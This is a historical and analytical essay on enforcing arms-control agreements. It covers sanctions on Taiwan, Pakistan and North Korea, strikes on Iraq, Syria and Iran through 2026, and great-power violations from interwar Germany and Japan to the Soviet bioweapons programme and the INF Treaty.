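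Taiwan took much longer to stop. Its government began a programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and by the mid-1970s it had a research reactor from Canada and a small reprocessing laboratory. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel. Hufbauer and colleagues count this as a success, but Pape counts it as a failure because the work continued. American officials returned in 1977 and made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. The programme revived in the 1980s. It ended only in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant and senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, left for the United States and Washington then forced Taiwan to close the reactor.

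Taiwan could hardly refuse American demands, because the United States supplied most of its weapons and the fuel for power stations that generated about half of its electricity by the mid-1980s. But enforcing the promise Taiwan made under threat still took repeated inspections, a well-placed informer and 12 years of attention from the United States.

### An enforcer with something better to do

In his thesis, Miller uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can stop even a programme already under way, provided the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being sanctioned. Pakistan's experience suggests that such a threat can easily lose its credibility.

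Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and worked harder at it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. American pressure helped persuade France not to finish a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, but Pakistan was also building an enrichment plant with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid, as a new American law required.

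The Soviet army invaded Afghanistan that December. The United States wanted to send weapons to the Afghan resistance, and the best route ran through Pakistan. In 1981 President Reagan agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid over six years, and Congress allowed him to waive the penalty. A 1985 law made further aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, kept certifying this until October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Bush then stopped, which ended the aid. By then Pakistan could probably build a bomb.

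During the 1980s, Pakistan had good reason to think the chance of a serious response was close to zero. The law had not changed much, but punishing Pakistan would have meant the United States giving up its war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Washington imposed sanctions after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, but lifted most of them after the attacks of September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

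Nobody can be sure that steadier pressure would have worked. Pakistan's leaders thought they needed a bomb to survive against India, and losing American aid in the 1990s did not make them give it up. The failure also had consequences beyond Pakistan, because Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to other countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya under a contract from a front company in Dubai. Carnegie also warned that the George W. Bush administration risked overlooking Pakistan by concentrating on three "evil" states.

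### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. The inspectors' measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In spring 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States began seeking UN sanctions and also considered bombing the site. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

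After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection. In return it would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and better relations with Washington. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, thought sanctions had been instrumental in getting North Korea to agree. But North Korea was responding to both a threat of war and an offer of aid, so the case would be unclear at best by Pape's criteria.

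The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, while construction of the promised reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment, and the fuel deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It then separated the plutonium in the stored fuel, and on 9 October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device.

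The Security Council answered each of the six tests with new sanctions, always unanimously:

| Nuclear test | Main measures that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Bans on heavy weapons, luxury goods and supplies for nuclear and missile programmes |
| May 2009 | Wider arms ban, cargo inspections, a panel of experts to monitor compliance |
| February 2013 | Restrictions on banking and transfers of cash |
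| January 2016 | Inspection of all cargo, first limits on coal and iron exports |
| September 2016 | A ceiling on coal exports |
| September 2017 | Ban on textile exports, limits on oil supplies |

For most of the first decade, the sanctions on North Korea barely touched its ordinary trade, most of which was with China. After missile launches in 2017, the Council banned all coal and seafood exports and ordered countries to send home North Koreans working abroad. North Korea had already tested five nuclear devices by the time the coal ban was adopted that August.

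The later sanctions hurt North Korea's economy. Exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 4 per cent. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close facilities at Yongbyon if the United States lifted the main sanctions imposed since 2016. President Trump refused because Kim would have kept his bombs and his other nuclear facilities. So heavy sanctions may have persuaded Kim to bargain over part of the programme, but not to give up the weapons he already had.

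In January 2020, Kim's government closed North Korea's borders to keep out Covid-19, and trade with China fell by about 80 per cent. The government stayed in power and continued to develop missiles, which gives some idea of how much hardship it could bear. An ISSF reviewer notes that North Korea's nuclear success did not fit most theories of international relations, but the country does resemble the insulated regime that Miller expected to ignore sanctions.

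### The monitors leave

The Council's unity did not last. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal for more sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed at the end of April. The panel had recently reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks, which had brought in about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023. Russia and China later used the same method against the panel on Iran.

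By then Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, although it had voted for the resolutions that banned such purchases. The two countries signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and thousands of North Korean soldiers went to fight for Russia that autumn. Russia now had the same kind of reason to protect North Korea as the United States once had for protecting Pakistan.

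The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. It can publish evidence of violations, but it has no authority from the Security Council, and Russia and China are not members. The UN sanctions have no expiry date, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. In 2026 they therefore still legally bind every UN member, but they depend largely on Russia and China, which border North Korea and have little wish to enforce them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads in January 2025.

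### Which violators are likely to yield?

Dependence on the enforcer seems to matter most. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two countries had previously been friendly, 33 per cent where relations were neutral, and 19 per cent where they were hostile. Sanctions succeeded in only nine cases between hostile countries, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it. A friendly country has more trade and aid to lose and worries less that giving way once will invite further demands. However, the states whose weapons most worry an enforcer are usually not friendly to it.

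Cooperation among sanctioning states helps only if it includes the countries on which the violator depends. Suppose a state does 90 per cent of its trade with one neighbour and 10 per cent with nine other countries. A coalition of those nine can threaten only a tenth of its trade. China was in that neighbour's position with North Korea, and it feared the collapse of Kim's government at least as much as it disliked the country's nuclear weapons. The United States, however, needed relatively little help against South Korea. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is "seldom decisive".

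Timing matters because a government threatened with sanctions before it starts a programme has only a plan to give up. Once the programme is running, stopping it means abandoning expensive plants and admitting a mistake to people who may have staked their careers on it. After a successful test, the government would have to surrender a weapon that already protects it. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, when much of its centrifuge equipment was still in boxes. Sanctions had been hurting the country for years, though the recent invasion of Iraq may also have influenced its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

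A government will bear almost any economic loss for a weapon it thinks it needs to survive. Enforcers can sometimes make the weapon less valuable to that government by offering protection instead, as the United States did for South Korea. This would be much harder with North Korea, whose government saw the United States as the main threat.

However much the violator values the weapon, it must also believe that the penalty will end if it complies. Suppose sanctions cost a government 250, but it expects enforcers to keep 100 of that in place because of other disputes, such as those over human rights or terrorism. Giving up the weapon would save it only 150, so the sanctions put no more pressure on it than a penalty of 150 would. For this reason, Miller (2019) recommended that the United States make relief prompt and substantial, and sometimes also lift sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons.

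A great power is hard to coerce in this way because it makes its own weapons and protects itself. But it may still depend on other countries for particular goods, such as the advanced chips used to train AI models.

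## What has military force achieved against weaker violators?

If economic pressure fails or works too slowly, a stronger state can try to destroy the weapons programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and notes that such attacks are relatively rare. The best-known targets are Iraq, Syria and Iran. None had a nuclear weapon, and all were much weaker than the states that attacked them, so force had a better chance of working against them than against a great power.

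### A reactor that had not started

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak, and began building it near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA had not found it in breach. But the Israeli government suspected that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli aircraft bombed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

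Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but destroying it delayed an Iraqi bomb only if the reactor would have helped to produce one. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that it would have. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that others would probably have detected any attempt. He also argues that the attack may have made Saddam more determined to have a bomb.

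Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators of a type the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. They wasted much effort, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

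Iraq never got a bomb, as defenders of the raid point out. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that the raid delayed the programme for much longer than technical problems alone would have done. But much of that delay came from the war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. If Saddam had waited a few more years before invading, Iraq might have built a bomb, and historians might now trace its origin to the Osirak raid.

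### Iraq under inspection

An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991. Its bombing did less damage to Iraq's nuclear programme than it could have, because the coalition didn't know where most of the programme was. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors later found more than 20.

Iraqi scientists had also begun rushing to make a single bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. Some of it was Osirak fuel that had survived the 1981 raid. The war interrupted this work before they had a weapon.

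In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 km. It kept an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq complied. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Roberts thinks the existing arms control treaties were essential to creating the will to impose such harsh terms.

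Iraqi officials obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away uranium separators. But Iraq had just lost a war, the embargo was still in place and American aircraft patrolled part of its airspace, so it gave up a great deal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA removed the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium in February 1994. Until 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons, and in 1996 inspectors destroyed Al Hakam, its main plant for making them.

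In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, the UN withdrew its inspectors, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Iraq then kept the inspectors out for almost four years. Braut-Hegghammer's article on the dangers of attacking Iran describes the air strikes on Iraq between 1991 and 2003 as "largely ineffectual". Iraq also had less reason to cooperate by the time of the 1998 bombing. A law passed weeks earlier had made Saddam's removal official American policy, so he could doubt that disarming would end the pressure on him.

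The inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. They found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and they supervised the destruction of dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam had wanted to rebuild his programmes once the sanctions ended. In the meantime, he had let others, especially Iran, suspect that he still had weapons.

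Military defeat, inspections and the embargo together disarmed Iraq, though how much each contributed is unclear. But Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal without witnesses or good records, so it could not prove that it had disarmed, and the United States then went to war to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### Syria's reactor and its poison gas

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. Photographs Israel had obtained from inside the building showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Syria belonged to the NPT but had not declared the building. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it, partly because American intelligence had not found the other plants that a weapons programme would need.

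The Syrian government denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up another building in its place. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Civil war broke out in spring 2011, and the Islamic State group later captured the area, so it might have seized a working reactor had one been there. This is probably the best case for a preventive strike, since one raid ended the known programme and Syria did not retaliate.

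Chemical weapons were harder to deal with. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, but it had promised in 1968 not to use them. President Obama threatened air strikes. The British parliament voted against taking part, and the US Congress seemed likely to vote against the strikes too. Syria still accepted a Russian-American plan in September to hand over its arsenal. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

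The United States might well not have carried out its threat to bomb Syria, but the threat removed more chemicals than bombing could have, without releasing any into the air. President Assad could give up his chemical weapons and stay in power, so even a modest chance of American bombing was probably enough to make him bargain. Russia, his main ally, also wanted to keep the United States out of the war.

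Assad had not given up his entire chemical weapons program, however. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed his government. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase the attacking aircraft had used, but the base was operating again within about a day. A year later, after a chlorine attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites connected with chemical weapons.

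Reports of chemical attacks became rare after April 2018, so the second strike may have deterred some. But by then the government had recaptured most of the rebel-held areas around Damascus and had less reason to use gas. Chlorine has many ordinary uses, so neither inspectors nor missiles could have removed it from the country. After Assad fell in December 2024, international inspectors began planning visits to more than 100 suspected sites, several times as many as he had declared.

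### What Iran agreed to in 2015

In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). After the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council demanded that Iran stop some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke perhaps 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

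Under the 2015 deal, Iran kept about 5,000 basic centrifuges enriching uranium. It sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and kept a small stock. It also stopped enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and accepted much wider inspections. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

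Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran waited about a year before exceeding the limits. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce the material for a bomb in about 12 days.

Two of Iran's largest nuclear steps followed attacks. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist believed to have led the earlier weapons work. Within days parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and fewer inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran responded by enriching to 60 per cent. It blamed Israel for both attacks. But Iran also had reason to seek leverage to get American sanctions lifted, so it might have taken some of these steps anyway.

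Inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). So even before the bombing began, they could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the fighting lasted until 24 June. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA counts seven damaged facilities that had contained nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor. Grossi said that states must never attack nuclear facilities. He also cited an earlier resolution by the agency's members, which said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

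The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the attacks, American intelligence estimated that Iran could build a weapon in three to six months. Afterwards, it estimated nine months to a year, according to sources in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. These estimates include the time to build the weapon as well as enrich the uranium, so they cannot be compared directly with the 12 days.

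The attacks were much less effective against the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that on the day they began, Iran had the following stock:

| Type of enriched uranium | Estimated stock, 13 June 2025 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Enriched up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 |
| Enriched up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 |
| Enriched up to 20 per cent | 184.1 |
| Enriched up to 60 per cent | 440.9 |
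| In other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

Before the attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. The agency and Western powers think most of the material survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check.

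Iran could finish the enrichment in a small plant. If it has one hidden group of 174 advanced centrifuges, each would do about five units of separation work a year. By the standard formula, the group could turn about 44 kg of the 60 per cent uranium into 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in under a month, roughly enough for one bomb. Iran would still have to convert the uranium into metal and build the weapon. The attacks may have made that harder by damaging other facilities and killing scientists.

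The attacks also prevented an inspection. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, Iran told the IAEA on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

Both the bombing and the sanctions contributed to the IAEA's loss of access in Iran. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. European governments had demanded that Iran resume full cooperation, account for its uranium and enter direct talks with the United States. Iran did not, and UN sanctions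 returned on 27 September. On 20 November the IAEA's Board asked for regular reports on the uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

### The war of 2026

By February 2026 American and Iranian officials were negotiating indirectly in Geneva, with Grossi as a technical adviser. On 27 February the agency reported that it had seen regular vehicle traffic on satellite images at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its highly enriched uranium. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

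This campaign mainly hit conventional military targets, but it also damaged a heavy-water plant, entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. After two months of war, American intelligence still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, according to Ynet's sources. The White House replied that the campaign had destroyed defence industries that Iran had used to shield its nuclear work. Losing those industries could make later raids easier even if it did not lengthen the time Iran needed to build a bomb.

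Iran retaliated against American bases and Gulf states and choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A truce began in April, but the United States then blockaded Iranian ports. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war in June, and fighting resumed in July. That month, American intelligence agencies judged the strikes unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) reported in August that the war was draining American military stocks and political support. By November, the Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost had reached $48.3 billion.

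In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments that proposed the September referral explain that the Board had repeatedly put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give the country time to cooperate. Inspectors visited Bushehr in June and September, but Iran kept them out of all its other declared facilities, including those that were not bombed in 2025.

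By November the agency could not account for the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, whether any were running, or whether the uninspected plant at Isfahan contained uranium. The agency cannot rule out that Iran diverted material to a weapon, but it has not concluded that Iran did so. The United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests how much the loss of inspectors mattered.

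Iran meanwhile continued to build underground. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, had used satellite images to track a fortified site built rapidly between Isfahan and Natanz since December 2025. The institute thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Trump has threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Iran denies doing nuclear work there, but inspectors have not been inside. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that Iran was building underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

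By early December there was still no settlement. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the security chief had again refused to send the enriched uranium abroad. On 4 December President Pezeshkian said Iran wanted a peaceful settlement but would defend itself.

### Why one raid was enough in Syria but not in Iran

Osirak and the Syrian reactor were large above-ground buildings that had not started operating. Both depended on foreign builders, so their owners could not easily replace them. Proposals to attack data centres that train forbidden AI models rely on a similar vulnerability. Iran, by contrast, had plants in several places, some deep underground, and its own engineers could make centrifuges. It could also move its most dangerous material by lorry. INSS had warned that Israel's enemies had learned from the two reactor raids and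 were building harder targets.

If a state can rebuild, its enemies have to keep finding and destroying what it builds. If an enforcer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each new plant in time to bomb it, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 73 per cent. If the first raid ends inspections and lowers the chance for each later plant to 60 per cent, its chance of stopping the next three is only 22 per cent. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

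This problem reduces the value of the delay from the June 2025 strikes. A year's delay gives enforcers a year to respond only if they know when work resumes. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors would probably have noticed a breakout at the declared plants within days or weeks.

Attacks may also make a government want the weapon more. In the earlier model, deterring a violator who valued a bomb at 100 took a penalty of 250, given a 40 per cent chance of a response that could not remove the gain. If an attack convinced the violator that only a bomb could prevent another attack, and it now valued the bomb at 150, the necessary penalty would rise to 375. Iraq after 1981 fits this pattern, and so perhaps does Iran after the sabotage of 2020 and 2021. Syria does not, since it appears to have given up on a reactor after 2007. There is no public proof that Iran has decided to build a bomb, even after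 two wars. Its leaders may want a bomb more than before but expect the United States or Israel to discover the attempt and attack again.

Threats have a better record than bombing at getting inspectors in. Iraq readmitted them in 2002 and Syria accepted them in 2013, when both governments still hoped that cooperation would prevent an attack. That incentive was much weaker after the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025. Iran also has a particular reason to distrust inspections. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that both attacks on Iran came a day after the IAEA published a finding or circulated a report about it. The reports may not have caused the attacks, but a government that expects more bombing has good reason to hide where its uranium is.

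Military force kept inspectors in Iraq after 1991, but only once a large army had defeated Saddam Hussein's and while an embargo blocked most of his oil income. No country has defeated Iran in a ground war, and none seems ready to try.

Enforcers also face a difficult choice about when to attack. An early attack can destroy a whole programme, as in Syria, but that is usually when the evidence that the state wants a bomb is weakest. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that might never have produced a bomb, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had already disarmed. If enforcers wait for proof, the state may already have moved its uranium into a tunnel, and once it has a finished weapon they would have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation.

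## What has happened when a great power broke an arms limit?

The governments that bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran had little doubt that they were stronger. Against a great power, the other parties are less sure of this. If they fail to enforce a limit, they may lack the strength or be unwilling to use it. Five cases since 1935 help tell these explanations apart.

### Germany calls a bluff

Jacobson (1984) points out in *The Crisis in Arms Control* that before 1945 states rarely limited arms by negotiation, but victors often disarmed the countries they defeated. The Treaty of Versailles did this to Germany in 1919. It allowed an army of 100,000 volunteers and banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft and submarines. It also kept German troops out of the Rhineland, next to France and Belgium, which left western Germany open to a French invasion if the German government broke the other terms.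 By the time Allied inspectors left in 1927, German pilots were training secretly in the Soviet Union.

Hitler made the violation public in March 1935. He revealed an air force, restored conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions, or more than 500,000 men. Britain, France and Italy protested, and the League of Nations condemned the breach. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany have submarines and a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's. Britain agreed to the new limit because Germany was already breaking the old one and might keep this one.

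On 7 March 1936 about 20,000 German soldiers marched into the Rhineland, though only about 3,000 advanced towards the French and Belgian borders. France had a much stronger army, but its commander, General Gamelin, counted 295,000 Germans there by including policemen and party paramilitaries, and he had no force ready for a small operation. To respond, France would have had to call up reservists on a large scale, seven weeks before an election and with the franc under pressure. Britain would not join in. French ministers also remembered 1923, when France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations and met passive resistance and British disapproval.

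Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled him saying that the next two days were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched. In terms of the earlier model, France could have imposed an enormous penalty, but Hitler guessed correctly that it was unlikely to respond.

Inaction also made later enforcement harder. Germany could now fortify its western border, so France could do less to help Czechoslovakia or Poland. Britain and France expanded their rearmament from 1936, a restorative response, but Germany had started earlier.

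Jacobson writes that no state "forcefully objected" as Germany abandoned its arms limits. He adds that people came to believe Britain and France had lacked the forces to deter Germany, and that by 1945 Western governments were perhaps more interested in having adequate forces than in reducing them. The belief about British and French forces fits 1939 much better than 1936, when France had enough soldiers to win.

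### Japan leaves by the front door

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited Japan to 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. Japanese admirals had wanted 70 per cent, which they thought was the least they needed to defeat an American fleet crossing the Pacific. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan cheated on some of these limits, for example by declaring the cruiser *Mogami* at 8,500 tons when the design was for about 9,500.

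Japan's main step was to leave the treaties legally. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in January 1936 it walked out of a conference on a replacement because the other powers refused it naval equality. The treaties expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, well over the old limit of 35,000.

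Britain, France and the United States had prepared a restorative response in their new treaty of March 1936, which kept the 35,000-ton battleship limit but let them raise it if a country outside the treaty built anything larger. In 1938 Japan refused to tell them what it was building, so they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The United States then built faster, and in July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent.

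Large warships take years to build, so the balance did not return immediately. Japanese planners estimated that their navy would reach about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941, the ratio Japan had wanted in 1922, but would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 over its expansion in China and Indochina, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The naval balance was only one of Japan's reasons, but a violator that can see a restorative measure coming has a reason to fight before it takes effect.

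### Forbidden germs

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A state could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From 1973 the Soviet government built a new network of laboratories and factories, called Biopreparat, disguised as a civilian drug industry. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Some of them apparently believed that the United States had kept a secret programme too.

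In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists thought this plausible until 1992, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city. The team found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

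Weak evidence in other cases made it harder to build a coalition. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using "Yellow Rain", supposedly a poison, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but some scientists thought the yellow spots were bee droppings. Roberts traces the allies' distrust of American evidence partly to this episode.

The United States could have restored the balance by making biological weapons again, but it saw little military use for them. It also didn't try very hard to punish the Soviet Union in other ways. Roberts recalls Fred Iklé's warning that a country harmed by a violation may not want to endanger long-term policies that seem more important than a single evasion.

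In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush complained to Mikhail Gorbachev privately, because they did not want to weaken him while he was ending the Cold War. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts hid much of the work.

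Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped after 1994, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The American government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Russia may therefore have returned only partly to compliance, and the largest improvement came when the Soviet state collapsed.

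### A radar in the wrong place

In the summer of 1983 American satellites photographed a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It clearly broke the ABM Treaty's rule that new early-warning radars must stand near a country's border and face outwards, because it was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. It would have helped detect missiles fired from submarines in the North Pacific, and its planners apparently chose the site because building on the Arctic coast would have cost more. American officials worried that it could also guide a nationwide missile defence.

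The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. In 1987 it let American congressmen look inside, and soon afterwards stopped construction. It then tried to trade the radar for American ones in Greenland and Britain, which it said were also illegal. The United States refused, and in 1988 it announced that it would sign no new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone.

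In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the structure, the size of an Egyptian pyramid, had openly violated the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes credit the repeated demands for an explanation for the Soviet decision. But Gorbachev also wanted the new treaty, START, more than he wanted an unfinished radar. Withholding START hurt him but did little harm to the United States, which could wait.

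This case does not fit easily into either of Iklé's two military categories, because the United States built nothing to match the radar. It had already ended its voluntary observance of SALT II in 1986, citing this and other violations. The political penalty was more effective, and it worked even though the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads.

### The missile Russia wanted

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

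In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. American officials later dated the first flight tests to 2008. By early 2019 they believed Russia had deployed about four battalions armed with it. Russia denied that the missile's range reached 500 km and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned weapons.

Some American politicians wanted to retaliate by leaving the INF Treaty. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued that this would do Moscow "a big favor". Russia had complained for a decade that the treaty denied it weapons it needed, probably with China in mind, but had stayed in to avoid the diplomatic damage of leaving. The United States had little use for the land-based missiles the treaty banned, since it already had cruise missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft.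 Acton proposed putting airships with radars over Eastern Europe, and later adding interceptors, so that Russia's new missile would give it little advantage.

This would have raised the chance that a response takes away the violator's gain (q in the earlier model) without the enforcers needing the banned weapon. Nobody tested the idea in Europe. In October 2015 one of the airships broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, cutting power lines with its cable, and Congress soon lost interest in the programme.

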